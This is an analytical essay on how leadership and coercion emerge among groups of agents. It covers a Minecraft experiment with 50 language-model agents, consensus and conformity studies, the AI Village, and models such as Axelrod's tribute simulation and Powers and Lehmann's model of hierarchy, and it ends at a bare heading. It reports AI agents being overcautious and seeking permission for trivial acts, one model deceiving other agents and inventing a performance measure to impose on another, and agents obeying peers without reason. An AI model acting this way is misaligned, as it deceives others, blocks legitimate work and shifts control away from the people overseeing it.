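Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials, build shelters and try to survive, is one such setting. *Agents in Games* (2026), from Y Combinator Labs, describes a Minecraft experiment called Civ50. The lab, part of the start-up investor Y Combinator, ran it with Olam Labs, which builds multi-agent environments for AI developers. They put 50 agents, all running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, into one world for three hours with the goal "Build a thriving civilization" and assigned no roles. The agents could message each other directly,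 use a shared workspace and consult a directory of all the agents.

Ada was the first name in the directory. The Argentine newspaper Ámbito reports in *Resultado inesperado* that 46 of the other 49 agents sent their first direct message to Ada, without discussing who should lead. If each agent had picked a recipient at random, Ada would have received about one of these messages. Ada then wrote a plan for the settlement and began deciding what to build, how to store supplies and who would do each task. Other agents asked it for permission before acting.

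Y Combinator Labs attributes the hierarchy to the order of the directory. This is plausible, because a direct message goes only to its recipient, so the agents could not easily have copied each other's first choice. But they need not have reasoned about what the others would expect, as Schelling's players presumably did. A language model may tend to start at the top of a list, and fifty copies of one model would share that tendency. The name may also have been a cause, since Ada Lovelace is one of the best-known figures in the history of computing. Showing each agent the directory in a different order would test this, because the first messages would scatter if position was the cause but still go to Ada if the name was.

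Either way, the arbitrary start soon gave the agents a real reason to consult Ada, because an agent that has heard from 46 others knows more than any other agent about what the group is doing. As in Bonabeau's model, an early advantage unrelated to ability could grow, though here no agent had to lose a fight for that to happen.

The offices and rules came later, in response to particular problems. Monsters come out at night in Minecraft, and the German newspaper Berliner Zeitung reported that 22 agents died before the twentieth minute. The colony's log listed 34 deaths by the end. Agents that died lost only their equipment and could return at once, but after the third night Ada told the agents to stop digging and exploring far away, and to wait in lit, closed shelters until they received a short task.

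The order made the agents safer but made food scarce. Ámbito describes how some became fishers, cooks and couriers. An agent called Ines kept a ledger of who was hungry and what was in each chest. When Ada threw a cooked chicken to a hungry agent called Noor, a third agent, Esme, picked it up and ate it. The group reviewed the incident and ruled that rations must go into labelled chests and nobody may throw food. Berliner Zeitung reports that the word "throw" appeared in 7 messages before the incident and 125 afterwards, 85 of them warnings.

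Some of the appointments were absurd. Four agents spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal, a fertiliser in Minecraft, and one block of wheat. Some agents asked for permission to clear grass. An agent called Bram wrote to eleven others asking for string for a fishing rod, and eventually killed a spider to get it. By the time the rod was ready, Bram was too hungry to walk to the water and gave it away. After three hours and about 5,900 messages, the colony was still crowded into shelters and short of food.

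Ada was probably a bottleneck. It received 616 direct messages during the run, or one every 17.5 seconds. In the ten-agent game, if a coordinator reaches only six of its nine followers and the other three wait, six jobs get done, which is worse than having no leader. Any of the three waiting agents could raise the expected total by picking a job at random, because four of the ten jobs are still free. A shared goal can therefore explain why agents settle on a coordinator, but not why they keep waiting for permission when waiting makes the whole group worse off.

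The waiting more likely comes from the model's training. According to Berliner Zeitung, the researchers had seen the same behaviour in agents that write software, which also fixate on one step or role and become overcautious as soon as something seems risky. Asking before acting makes an assistant useful to a human user, but among 50 such assistants it gives authority to whichever agent receives the questions.

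Civ50 was a single run with a single model, as Berliner Zeitung points out. The 46 first messages are far too many to be a coincidence, but the same model wrote all of them, so they are not 46 independent pieces of evidence. The run shows that a leader can emerge when agents have a shared goal, a way to communicate and a common directory, but not whether one usually does or which of the three conditions are necessary. The shared goal may not have been necessary for the first step, since agents with private goals might also have written to the first name on the list.

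### How GPT and Claude teams differed

The researchers also had teams of agents play against each other. In Bed Wars, a version of Minecraft in which each team defends its base and tries to destroy the other's, ten GPT-6.1 Sol agents faced ten agents running Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ámbito reports that the GPT teams won six of nine games. In Mindustry, a game of factory-building and military strategy, the teams had 50 agents each, and the GPT teams won six of seven games.

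In Mindustry, the GPT agents tended to divide up tasks and work together on shared objectives, while the Claude agents approved strategies through a system of proposals. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* adds that the researchers compared the GPT teams to a hive and found that the Claude teams had a single leader but made decisions in a roughly democratic way. A group can have both a leader and a voting procedure, as a committee with a chair does. Judging how much power the Claude leaders had would require knowing how often the other agents rejected their proposals.

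Comparing Mindustry with Civ50 may be more informative than comparing the two companies' models. GPT agents queued for Ada's approval in Civ50's survival world but worked without such an obvious leader in Mindustry. Having an enemy may have made waiting riskier, or the jobs may have been easier to identify, which would make a leader less useful. The games differed in too many ways to tell. But the comparison is evidence against the idea that GPT agents with a shared goal will always gather around one leader.

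The scores are weak evidence of which form of organisation works better. Two evenly matched teams would get a result at least as lopsided as 6–3 in about half of all nine-game series, and at least as lopsided as 6–1 in a seven-game series one time in eight. The winners may also have been better at the games. Tom's Hardware reports that when a faulty tool stopped agents from breaking blocks in Bed Wars, the GPT agents diagnosed the fault and shared workarounds, while several Claude agents concluded that breaking blocks was impossible.

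### How large groups agree on an arbitrary choice

Choosing a leader in a coordination game means agreeing on something arbitrary. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024, later published in *Science Advances*), De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia tested whether language-model agents can reach such an agreement when nothing favours either option.

At the start, half of the agents in a group support one option and half support the other. The procedure then repeats these steps:

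1. The program picks one agent at random.
2. The agent receives a list of all the other agents, under random names, with the option that each supports.
3. The agent replies with the option it wants to support, and the program updates the list.

The agents have no memory of earlier steps, get no reward for agreeing, and are not told to agree. The options are meaningless letters, "k" and "z", because the models strongly preferred "yes" to "no". The program also swaps the two letters at random to cancel out any remaining preference.

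The researchers ran groups of 50 agents 20 times per model, long enough for each agent to choose about ten times. Groups running Claude 3 Opus or GPT-4 Turbo reached full agreement every time, while those running Claude 3 Haiku or GPT-3.5 Turbo never did.

One formula describes nearly all the models. Let $m$ be the lead of the first option, meaning the number of agents that support it minus the number that support the second, divided by the size of the group. The probability that an agent chooses the first option is then

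$$P(m) = \frac{1}{2}\left[\tanh(\beta m) + 1\right]$$

The parameter $\beta$, the *majority force*, measures how strongly agents follow the majority. At $\beta = 0$ every choice is a coin toss, and at very high values an agent always sides with the majority. Physicists use the same formula to describe how the atoms in a magnet align. De Marzo and colleagues found that the formula fitted every model except GPT-3.5 Turbo, which leaned slightly against small majorities.

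Suppose 30 of 50 agents support "k", so that $m = 0.2$. If $\beta$ is 3, the next agent chooses "k" with a probability of 77%. That is more than the 60% who already support it, so the majority tends to grow. If $\beta$ is 0.5, the probability is only 55%, and the majority tends to shrink. The dividing line is $\beta = 1$. For small leads, $\tanh(\beta m)$ is close to $\beta m$, so new choices favour the leading option by an average margin of about $\beta$ times the current lead. If $\beta$ is above 1, that margin is larger than the lead, so each new choice tends to increase the lead slightly.

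A growing majority may still stop short of unanimity. With $\beta = 1.5$, the group settles at about 93% on one side, because the few agents that leave the majority balance the few that join it. Full agreement requires such stray choices to be rare in the whole group. When everybody else agrees, an agent dissents with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$, so a group of $N$ agents produces about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters per round. This number falls below 1 when

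$$\beta > \frac{1}{2}\ln N$$

which is also the threshold that De Marzo and colleagues derive by a more careful method. It is about 2 for 50 agents and about 3.5 for 1,000. Above it, the time needed to agree rises only slowly as the group grows. Below it, the time rises exponentially, so a large group will in practice never agree.

The threshold rises with group size, while for most models the majority force falls. The two meet at the largest group size that can reliably agree, which was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's majority force was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group the researchers tried. These models all date from 2024 or earlier, and more capable models generally had higher limits, so current ones may well agree in larger groups. The evidence for the largest groups is thin, however, because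 the researchers timed GPT-4 Turbo only once with 1,000 agents.

Groups above the limit can break up. In one simulation, 150 Llama agents made a series of such choices, splitting whenever they failed to agree, until the groups were small enough to stay together. If they had been choosing whom to follow, they could have ended up in several groups, each with its own leader. Having rival coordinators can waste as much work as having none.

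### From conformity to leadership

No agent leads in these experiments. A leader is an agent whose proposals others regularly follow, but here every agent's choice carries the same weight. If any one of 50 agents changes sides, $m$ moves by 0.04. The agents also have no work to divide. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) points out that real cooperation would require agents to understand what others know and to resist the majority when it is wrong, and the experiment tested neither.

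Conformity produces a leader if the agents agree on whom to ask next time. If the options were "take assignments from Ada" and "take assignments from Bram" instead of "k" and "z", a group with a strong majority force would settle on one of them. If it chose Ada, Ada's choices would from then on count for more than Bram's. This remains a conjecture, because the formula describes a choice between two meaningless options, while a group choosing a leader may have 50 candidates with different histories. In Civ50, the directory seems to have determined the choice before there was any majority to follow. Once agents could see others deferring to Ada, conformity may have helped it remain leader.

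*Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) describes two follow-up studies, not yet peer reviewed at the time, that suggest how some agents could gain extra influence. The first adapted Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, in which people gave plainly wrong answers to match a group. The models judged simple images correctly every time when alone, but often gave a wrong answer after learning that others had chosen it. A label alone can also give one agent's opinion more weight than another's, since the models conformed more when the prompt described the others as "scientists" or "judges" than when it described them as "kids" or "chatbots".

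The second study added a few agents that never changed their position to groups of 50. These stubborn agents could win over all the rest, even to a position that the others' training disfavoured. The group kept the new position after the researchers removed the stubborn agents. An agent can therefore gain influence by persisting, even if it has no special knowledge and the others don't treat it as a leader.

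### Agents that appoint themselves

Persistence also seems to matter in the AI Village, a long-running project in which 27 agents, each using a different model, work on goals that the operators set. The agents have internet access and a group chat. Some models tend to appoint themselves leader. DeepSeek-V3.2 has the strongest tendency to do this, and OpenAI's Sol has recently been the least inclined to take charge. The tendency doesn't correlate with a model's capability or good behavior. DeepSeek-V3.2 is also the model that the operators have most often caught deceiving other agents.

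An announcement such as "I'll coordinate this" can work like first place in a directory, because it singles out one agent in front of everyone. It works only if the others go along, which is hard to predict in the Village. Agents often accept instructions from each other for no clear reason. When the operators asked them to train a leader of their own, GPT-5.5 wrote an inadequate specification, and Claude Opus 4.7 immediately agreed and expanded on it. But another time, DeepSeek-V3.2 made up a performance measure and tried to hold Gemini 2.5 Pro to it, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused to support this.

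Agents may get sidetracked even when their goal is explicitly about leadership. When the operators told the agents to elect a leader in January 2026, the GPT agents worked on infrastructure for the election instead.

These observations come from an open-ended project, not a controlled comparison, but they cover a mixed group of models, which Civ50 did not. Fifty copies of one model are likely to respond to a directory in the same way. Models in a mixed group differ in how readily they take charge, so one may become the leader because of its training. The operators also wrote the goals and provided the group chat, where any agent that tries to lead can address the others.

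### Whether these leaders could punish refusal

Ada had many followers but little power to make them obey. The researchers had given it no special role, and its orders were only messages. Agents that went outside at night risked being killed by the game's monsters, whether or not Ada had forbidden it. Because Ada did not control the monsters, its warnings about them were advice.

The food supply was the most likely source of real power. By the second half of the run, many agents depended on rations, and a leader could have threatened to withhold food from anyone who left the shelter. Neither Ámbito nor Berliner Zeitung reports such a threat. It would also have been hard to carry out, because any player can open an ordinary Minecraft chest. A label with Noor's name on it protects Noor's fish only as long as the other agents respect it. To starve an agent, Ada would have needed Ines to manage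 the ledger and most of the colony to refuse that agent food.

That route to coercion matters because the leader needs no more strength or access than anyone else. Once agents regularly follow one another's assignments, the group can punish on the leader's behalf. Civ50 produced several of the necessary parts, including a record of who received what, rules about food, and agents assigned to apply those rules.

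Threats could not have worked in the majority-force experiments. The agents could exchange only a choice between two letters, and they had no memory, so none could have known that it had been threatened or punished before. In the AI Village, a self-appointed leader can argue and keep asking, but other agents can refuse, as Sonnet did. It is also unclear what, if anything, the agent that coordinated the July 2026 swarm could do to agents that ignored it.

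Adding an agent to Civ50 that politely declines every assignment would test this directly. If the others worked around it, Ada's leadership would depend only on agreement. If they cut its rations until it complied, a shared goal and a ledger would have been enough to produce coercion.

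## How stronger agents extract tribute from weaker ones

In *A Model for the Emergence of New Political Actors*, the political scientist Robert Axelrod (1995) simulates ten small states that can demand payment from each other and go to war if the target refuses. Every state can therefore punish refusal, whereas Ada had no way to punish an agent that ignored its orders. The states share no goal, and nobody outside the group protects the weak or punishes the strong.

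### The rules of the tribute model

The ten agents stand in a circle, so each has two neighbours. Each starts with a random amount of wealth between 300 and 500. A run lasts 1,000 years, and the same things happen every year:

1. The program picks three agents at random, one after another, and gives each a chance to demand tribute.
2. An agent that makes a demand chooses one target, which at first has to be a neighbour.
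3. The target pays or fights. Paying costs it 250, or everything it has if that is less, and the demander receives the money.
4. In a fight, each side loses 25% of the other side's wealth, so the weaker side loses more.
5. At the end of the year, every agent gains 20 from a harvest.

A demander prefers a target that is weak but can still pay a lot. The target's vulnerability is $(W_A - W_T)/W_A$, where $W_A$ is the demander's wealth and $W_T$ is the target's. The demander multiplies this by the payment it could get and picks the target with the highest result. For example, a demander with 500 gives a neighbour with 400 a score of 0.2 × 250 = 50, and a neighbour with 300 a score of 0.4 × 250 = 100. A neighbour with only 50 scores 0.9 × 50 = 45, because it can hand over no more than 50. If neither neighbour is weaker than the demander, it makes no demand.

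(The paper describes the possible payment as the larger of 250 and the target's wealth. That must be a slip, because the source code, Complexity of Cooperation Web Site's *Tribute40.p*, uses the smaller.)

### When paying is cheaper than fighting

The target fights only if fighting would cost it less than paying. In Axelrod's example, an agent with 500 units of wealth demands tribute from a neighbour with 400. Fighting would cost the neighbour 125 and paying would cost 250, so the neighbour fights. The demander loses 100 and gets nothing.

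Other agents can join either side, as described below. Let $A$ be the total strength of the demander's side, $D$ the total strength of the target's side, and $W$ the target's own wealth. The target bears a share $W/D$ of its side's losses, so it pays if

$$0.25\,A \times \frac{W}{D} \ge \min(250,\, W)$$

A target without allies fights alone, so $D = W$. If its wealth is 250 or more, it pays only when the demander's side has at least 1,000. If its wealth is less than 250, it pays when the demander's side has at least four times as much.

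| Strength of demander's side | Target's wealth | Help from target's allies | Cost of paying | Cost of fighting | Target's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 0 | 250 | 125 | fights |
| 1,000 | 400 | 0 | 250 | 250 | pays |
| 1,000 | 400 | 200 | 250 | 167 | fights |
| 1,500 | 400 | 200 | 250 | 250 | pays |
| 500 | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 | pays |

No agent starts with more than 500, so the first demands in every run lead to fights. Those fights then make tribute possible. In Axelrod's example, an agent with 400 fights one with 300. The stronger loses 75 and the weaker loses 100, so the gap grows from 100 to 125. As long as both can cover their losses, every fight widens the gap by a quarter and destroys a quarter of their combined wealth. Ignoring harvests, three fights would leave these two with about 245 and 50. The weaker would then pay its 50 at the next demand, after the stronger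 had lost about 155 in the fights.

This works much like the winner effect in Bonabeau's model, except that Axelrod didn't need a separate strength score, because his agents fight with the same wealth they fight over. In Axelrod's model, the agents must start with unequal wealth, although a difference of a single unit is enough to start a war. If all ten started with exactly 400, none would find a weaker neighbour to demand tribute from, and equal harvests would keep them equal for all 1,000 years.

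The threat also has to be credible. If an agent with wealth of 1,000 threatens one with 400 and the target refuses, attacking would cost the demander 100 and bring in nothing that year. A demander that cared only about the immediate result would back down, and a target that knew this would never pay. Axelrod avoids the problem by making demanders always attack after a refusal, reasoning that they need to protect their reputation. But his agents keep no record of who carried out earlier threats, so a reputation would not help them.

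An agent that planned ahead could attack for a different reason, to weaken the target before the next demand. The fight would leave the attacker with 900 and the target with 150, and the target would hand over everything it had at the next demand. This would more than make up for the 100 the attacker lost in the fight, provided no other agent got to the target first.

The payments are coercion in the strict sense. The target would keep its wealth if left alone, and the demander threatens to attack only if the target refuses to pay. The threat causes the payment, because a target pays only when it would lose at least as much in the threatened fight.

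### How payers become allies

Each agent's commitment to every other agent starts at 0% and can rise to 100%. Two agents' commitment to each other rises by 10 percentage points when one pays tribute to the other or when they fight on the same side, and falls by 10 points when they fight on opposite sides.

When a fight breaks out, an agent next to one of the sides joins the side it is more committed to, or stays neutral if it is equally committed to both. An ally contributes wealth in proportion to its commitment, so one that has 600 and is 50% committed adds 300 to its side's strength. Agents further away can join only if everyone between them and that side also joins. Agents know each other's wealth and commitments, so they can work out in advance who would help whom.

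Allies also let an agent demand tribute from agents that are not its neighbours. Agent 5 can make a demand on agent 8 if agents 6 and 7 both side with agent 5.

Axelrod follows agent 5 through the early years of his first run. In year 9, it made a demand on agent 4, which fought and lost more wealth than agent 5 did. A year later, agent 4 paid. Agent 5 must have had at most 680 in wealth at that point, so agent 4 must have had 170 or less. In year 11, agent 5 used agent 4's support to make a demand on agent 3, which also paid. When agent 2 refused to pay in year 14, agents 3 and 4, which had both paid tribute to agent 5, helped it fight agent 2.

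These alliances then grow into groups. In the second run, the agents had only weak commitments to nearby agents in year 25. In year 35, agents 3 and 4 fought agents 5, 6 and 7, which strengthened commitments within each side and weakened any between the sides. By year 45, some fights involved all ten agents. By year 50, the agents had split into two clusters with no commitments between them. Axelrod counts a group as a cluster if all its members are at least 50% committed to each other, which takes five payments or shared fights if nothing reduces their commitment in the meantime. In many other cases, one or two agents belonged to both clusters.

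A small commitment between two agents is enough to start this process. When Axelrod gave two neighbours a 10% commitment to each other at the start and everyone else none, the two became fully committed and both tended to prosper. An agent that neither gave nor received commitments did very badly, probably in part because it could demand tribute only from its two neighbours. An agent gets about three chances per decade to demand up to 250, so it could collect 75 a year on average, but its two neighbours together harvest only 40 a year.

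The strongest member of a cluster protects the others and also takes their wealth. It demands tribute from whichever member currently offers the best combination of weakness and wealth. Paying makes that member a less attractive target, so the next demand usually falls on someone else. This unplanned rotation keeps the other members from becoming strong. Occasionally one escapes these demands for long enough to start collecting tribute itself. In the third run, agent 5 grew rich this way in the same cluster as agent 7, which was already powerful.

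### Whether a cluster is a new political actor

Axelrod used three criteria to test whether a cluster behaves like a single state: the strongest member controls the others, the members act together, and outsiders treat them as a unit. The clusters largely met these criteria. Nobody inside a cluster fought its strongest member, the strong protected the weak, and the members attacked and defended together.

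The members didn't rebel, although Axelrod points out that several could have joined forces against the strongest. Once all the members are 100% committed to each other, they are equally committed to both sides of any internal dispute and stay neutral, so each faces the strongest alone. The model's rules then lead each member to obey, because it won't make a demand on a stronger agent and it pays any demand from an agent with wealth of 1,000 or more.

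The same neutrality allows civil wars between lesser members. If the strongest member is equally committed to both, it stands aside while they fight.

The evidence that outsiders recognise the clusters is also weak. The program lets every agent calculate which others would join a fight, so outsiders take a cluster into account as soon as it forms. Axelrod acknowledges this assumption.

### Five runs, five histories

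Axelrod ran the model five times with the same settings. The runs differed only in the agents' random starting wealth and the order in which they took their turns, but the results were very different. The first run had three rich agents and a disastrous series of wars around year 900. The second had four rich agents, no fights after year 200, and steadily growing wealth. The third had two rich agents and fighting on and off throughout.

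The model needs some initial inequality to get going, but starting rich gave agents no long-run advantage. Of the 50 agents in the five runs, 14 ended with wealth above 10,000, and half of those had started with below-average wealth. A rich agent attracts demands from other strong agents, and it may also fight neighbours that refuse to pay.

Axelrod's standard of success is also modest. An agent that nobody ever disturbed would have wealth of about 20,400 after 1,000 harvests, so an agent could count as successful with half that.

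The disaster in the first run began in year 911, when agent 10 made a demand on its neighbour, agent 9, and agents 5 to 9 went to war with the other five. Agent 5 was the richest, but it was only 10% committed to agent 9, so it contributed 10% of its wealth and lost little. Later that year, agent 9 attacked agent 10, and agent 5 contributed 20%. The same sides fought five more wars from 915 to 918. Each war increased the commitments within the two sides, so the next did more damage. The fighting destroyed over three quarters of the total wealth. Axelrod compares this to the historian Paul Kennedy's idea of imperial overstretch, in which great powers take on more commitments than they can sustain. In this model, a leader that can force its followers to pay still can't stop them from starting a war that it will have to join.

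Even in runs of 10,000 years, the model didn't settle down, and strong agents kept rising and falling. Ortiz, Cosenza and colleagues (2008) ran the model on regular networks and found that the sizes of its conflicts follow a power law, meaning that small conflicts are common, huge ones are rare, and there is no typical size. Historical data show a similar pattern.

In one variant of the model, agents did much better when they demanded nothing from targets that would lose less by fighting than by paying, which suggests that many of the wars came from a crude decision rule. In another, every agent could reach every other, as states with navies can, and a single powerful agent tended to dominate. Programs that share a network are closer to this second variant than to ten states in a circle.

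### Unequal wealth without coercion

Unequal resources don't lead to threats unless the agents have some way to threaten. Sugarscape, a simulation described in *Growing Artificial Societies* (Epstein and Axtell, 1996), illustrates this. Its agents live on a grid where sugar grows. At each step, an agent looks in four directions, moves to the best free site it can see, collects the sugar there and burns some. It dies if it runs out.

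In *The Specification of Sugarscape* (Kehoe, 2015), agents that replace dead ones start with 5 to 25 units of sugar. Agents also differ in how far they can see and how much sugar they burn per step, so their savings diverge over time. Among agents that collect 3 units per step, one that burns 1 saves 100 units in 50 steps, one that burns 2 saves 50, and one that burns 3 saves nothing.

The result is a few rich agents and many poor ones. In the original run of 250 agents, the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, rose from 0.23 to 0.50. Runestone Academy's *Wealth Inequality* describes a replication in which half the agents ended up with about 20 units or less, while the richest had more than 150.

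The rich agents have no power over the poor ones. Under these rules, an agent affects the others only by occupying a site or eating the sugar before they get there. It can't hire anyone, demand anything or withhold food in return for obedience. Epstein and Axtell also added a second resource, spice, and let agents trade. The landscape could then support more agents, but in some circumstances inequality increased. A growing gap in wealth is therefore no sign that the rich are threatening anyone. (Other versions let agents inherit wealth, which bears on how a position outlasts its holder.)

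*Sugar Scapes* (2024) describes another version, in which agents belong to two tribes and can kill. An agent ignores sites occupied by members of its own tribe or by richer members of the other tribe, and it avoids sites that would expose it to retaliation. It then moves to the most rewarding remaining site and kills any occupant. The reward is the sugar on the site plus the victim's wealth, up to a fixed limit.

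If that limit is high, each killing makes the attacker rich enough to attack more agents and safer from retaliation, so early success leads to more success. If it is low, an attacker gains little more than it would from an empty site. Published results are hard to compare because, as Kehoe found, researchers disagree about what several of Sugarscape's rules mean. Results also depend on whether the agents act one at a time or all at once.

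Killing an agent to take its wealth is force, not coercion, because the victim can't save itself by paying. It also brings in wealth only once, and at most 150 from an agent that has 150. In Axelrod's model, an agent that hands over 150 survives, harvests another 20 every year, and can be made to pay again, because Axelrod let even a bankrupt agent keep its land and its harvest.

In the models in Lars-Erik Cederman's *Emergent Actors in World Politics* (1997), a state can defeat a neighbour and absorb its land as a province ruled by the conqueror's capital. Over time, this can leave fewer, larger states. These states are easier to identify than Axelrod's clusters, but they are weaker evidence that hierarchy emerges, because the program puts a defeated state under a capital as soon as it loses. The members of Axelrod's clusters stay separate, and each decides in each dispute whether to pay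 and whom to support.

### What Axelrod assumed and what emerged

Axelrod claims only to have shown that simple rules *can* produce larger political actors from smaller ones, and he lists the minimal conditions for this as an open question. He built the threat into the rules because the historical sociologist Charles Tilly had argued that extortion was central to the formation of states. The model can therefore show who pays whom, how the agents divide into groups, and when the groups ruin each other, but it can't explain why agents begin to threaten each other.

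Axelrod's variations show that coercion and clusters depend on different rules. In one, agents ignored wealth when they made demands, and every target fought instead of paying. Shared fights and growing commitments still produced two clear clusters, one of which ended up with almost all the wealth. Conversely, the agents with wealth of 400 and 300 got as far as tribute without any commitments. Axelrod doesn't report a run in which nobody forms commitments, but setting the 10-point commitment step to zero in his program would produce one. Strong agents would probably still collect tribute from their neighbours, and no larger groups would form.

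Eckhart Arnold argued that Axelrod's earlier simulations of cooperation don't apply to real societies because a modified version can overturn their conclusions, according to *Artificial Leviathan* (2024), which puts language-model agents into a similar world. This objection is also relevant to the tribute model, which holds up fairly well under the changes that Axelrod tried. Clusters formed whether or not anyone paid, and strong agents kept emerging over much longer runs. But he did not report reversing the most doubtful rule, that paying tribute makes the payer more committed to the agent that threatened it.

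Axelrod's reason for this rule is that an agent that pays is partly dominated by the agent it pays and may have to help it next time. It seems just as plausible that the payer would resent that agent. If paying had made agent 4 less committed to agent 5, or left its commitment at 0, agent 4 would have stayed neutral in year 11. Agent 5 could not have reached agent 3 without agent 4's support, so it would have had to keep collecting from its two neighbours.

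## Why followers accept a leader and when they combine against one

In Axelrod's tribute model, an agent that pays a stronger one becomes more willing to fight for it, but only because Axelrod wrote that rule into the model. Followers have a better reason to support a leader if they earn more under it than they would without it. That gain sets an upper limit on what the leader can take from them. How much it actually takes depends on whether the followers can replace it, leave, or join forces against it.

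### Paying a leader to punish free riders

A leader in a pure coordination game needs no power to punish, because each follower does best by following. This changes when everyone wants the same result but would rather leave the work to others. *A theory of leadership in human cooperative groups* (Hooper, Kaplan and Boone, 2010) studies this problem with a public goods game. In each round, every member of a group of $n$ decides whether to contribute. A contributor gives up $c$ and produces a benefit $b$, which the whole group shares equally. The contributor gets back only $b/n$, so it gains overall only if $b/n > c$.

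Hooper and colleagues mostly set $c$ at 1 and vary $b$. With $b = 2$ and a group of 20, a member who contributes gives up 1 and gets back 0.1, so nobody contributes and everybody earns 0, although each would earn 1 per round if all contributed.

The members could police each other. Suppose one of them watches all the others and punishes anyone who doesn't contribute. Watching reduces the monitor's payoff by 0.05 per member per round. Each punishment reduces the monitor's payoff by 0.15 and the target's by 1.5, which is enough to make the target contribute from then on. After each round there is a 90% chance of another, so a game lasts ten rounds on average.

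In a group of five, the monitor loses 1.4 in the first round and then earns 0.8 in each later round, which more than makes up for the loss. In a group of 20, it loses 4.7 in the first round and then earns only 0.05 per round, because watching 19 others uses up nearly all the gain. With these numbers, a lone monitor gains overall only in groups of up to 13. Even in those groups, monitoring is fragile, because a member that contributes but leaves the watching to somebody else does better than the monitor.

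Now suppose the group adds a leader, who produces nothing but watches all $n$ members, punishes free riders, and takes a share $t$ of the benefits as a tax. If everybody contributes and pays, the leader earns $(tb - c_m)n$ per round, where $c_m$ is the cost of watching one member, and each member earns $(1-t)b - c$. Both do better than they would without cooperation if

$$\frac{c_m}{b} < t < 1 - \frac{c}{b}$$

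With the numbers above, any tax between 2.5% and 50% satisfies this. The range narrows to 4.4–33% if members contribute and pay only after the leader has punished them once for each offence. Group size doesn't affect either range, so a leader can sustain cooperation in groups far too large for mutual monitoring.

| Arrangement in a group of 20 | Each member earns per round | The leader earns per round |
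|---|---|---|
| No leader, nobody contributes | 0 | – |
| Leader takes 4.8% | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Leader takes 25% | 0.50 | 9 |
| Leader takes 50% | 0 | 19 |

Followers can therefore be better off with a leader that takes a lot from them. Hooper and colleagues still expect the tax to settle near 4.8%, where leader and members earn the same, because they assume that several candidates are willing to lead and that members choose the one who charges the least. A leader can charge more if it monitors better than its rivals, or if members would lose earnings by replacing it. For example, if removing the leader would lose each member the equivalent of 0.2 per round, the leader can raise each member's tax by almost that much and collect nearly 4 more per round.

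The members accept this arrangement voluntarily, but it is coercive because they contribute under threat of a loss, and in effect they pay the leader to coerce them all. Hooper and colleagues don't explain where the leader's power to punish comes from. They also don't let members use the same punishment, which does little harm to the punisher, against a leader that takes too much.

Some human societies have leaders in roughly the circumstances that the model predicts. In Lamalera, Indonesia, managers oversee sperm whale hunts, which need crews of eight to twelve men, but people in the same community fish with hooks or nets without a manager. The Inuit of northern Alaska hunted bowhead whales in crews under a chief. The nearby Mackenzie Inuit drove smaller beluga whales into shallow water from one-man kayaks, and each hunter kept the animals he harpooned. That left less free riding to prevent,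 and leadership was much weaker.

But large projects don't always need a leader. The archaeologist Timothy Earle found in 1978 that households can often maintain very large irrigation systems without central management, although defence, water rights and disputes seemed to require it. Hooper and colleagues also point out that the strong may simply assert themselves more when conflict increases, so finding leaders where there is conflict doesn't prove that followers wanted them.

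### How a useful leader becomes a despot

Hooper and colleagues fix the size of the group, but *An evolutionary model explaining the Neolithic transition from egalitarianism to leadership* (Powers and Lehmann, 2014) lets it grow and lets agents leave a leader they dislike. Powers and Lehmann wanted to explain why small, fairly equal groups of hunter-gatherers gave way to large, unequal societies after farming spread. If a despot needs soldiers to make people obey, and needs those people's surplus to pay the soldiers, it is hard to explain how the first despot gained power.

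Their agents live on 50 patches of land, each of which can initially support about 20 agents with a leader and about 20 without. Every generation goes through the same steps:

1. On each patch, the program picks a leader at random from the agents that prefer to have one. The agents that don't want a leader form a separate group on the same patch.
2. Each group tries to produce a surplus, for instance by building an irrigation system.
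3. If a group with a leader succeeds, the leader keeps a share $z$ of the surplus and uses it to have more children. The rest increases the number of agents that the land can support.
4. The children inherit their parents' preferences, with occasional mutations. A follower's child moves to another patch if the leader kept more than the child tolerates. A fraction of those that move die on the way.

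A group of $n$ agents produces a surplus with probability $e^{-\gamma n}$, so larger groups fail more often. Powers and Lehmann assume that leaders make this problem much smaller. In their main example, $\gamma$ is 0.1 without a leader and 0.01 with one. The formulas then give these results for a group of 40:

| | Chance of a surplus | Extra agents the land supports if it succeeds | Average over successes and failures |
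|---|---|---|---|
| No leader | 1.8% | 86 | 1.6 |
| Leader keeps 20% | 67% | 80 | 53.5 |
| Leader keeps 80% | 67% | 33 | 22.1 |

Followers whose leader keeps 80% of the surplus still gain about 14 times as much on average as agents without a leader. In the simulations, a preference for hierarchy therefore spread through populations that started without leaders. Leaderless groups grew from 20 agents to about 40, and groups with leaders reached about 80. When Powers and Lehmann reduced $\gamma$ for leaderless groups from 0.1 to 0.02, so that a leader helped much less, hierarchy did not spread.

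The growth of the group then makes hierarchy hard to reverse, because followers and leaderless agents compete for space and other resources. By the model's formula, a single leaderless agent has about 1.2 children on a patch with 20 agents in the hierarchical group, but only 0.6 on a patch with 80. Leaderless agents can therefore recover only while the hierarchical group has fewer than about 32 members. Hierarchy appeared but kept collapsing when a surplus could add at most 20 to the number of agents a patch could support, and it lasted when a surplus could add up to 200.

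How much of the surplus a leader keeps depends mainly on how dangerous it is to move away. When moving was safe, followers' children readily left greedy leaders. Those leaders lost the workers who produced the surplus, so leaders that shared most of it did best. When moving was dangerous, agents that tolerated a greedy leader had more descendants than agents that left, and leaders came to keep more. Even with a 20% risk of dying on the way, leaders kept a large share.

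Powers and Lehmann say that followers voluntarily tolerate this despotism. It is at least not coercion in the strict sense, since the leader takes its share without threatening anybody. Their result explains extreme inequality between a leader and its followers, and shows how followers can lose their alternatives before anyone threatens them. But it assumes that leaders actually help. A later model, *From disorganized equality to efficient hierarchy*, removes part of that assumption. Its agents differ only in how strongly they influence others. This difference alone lets groups decide faster, which can be enough for hierarchy to evolve as groups grow.

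### The EOS project

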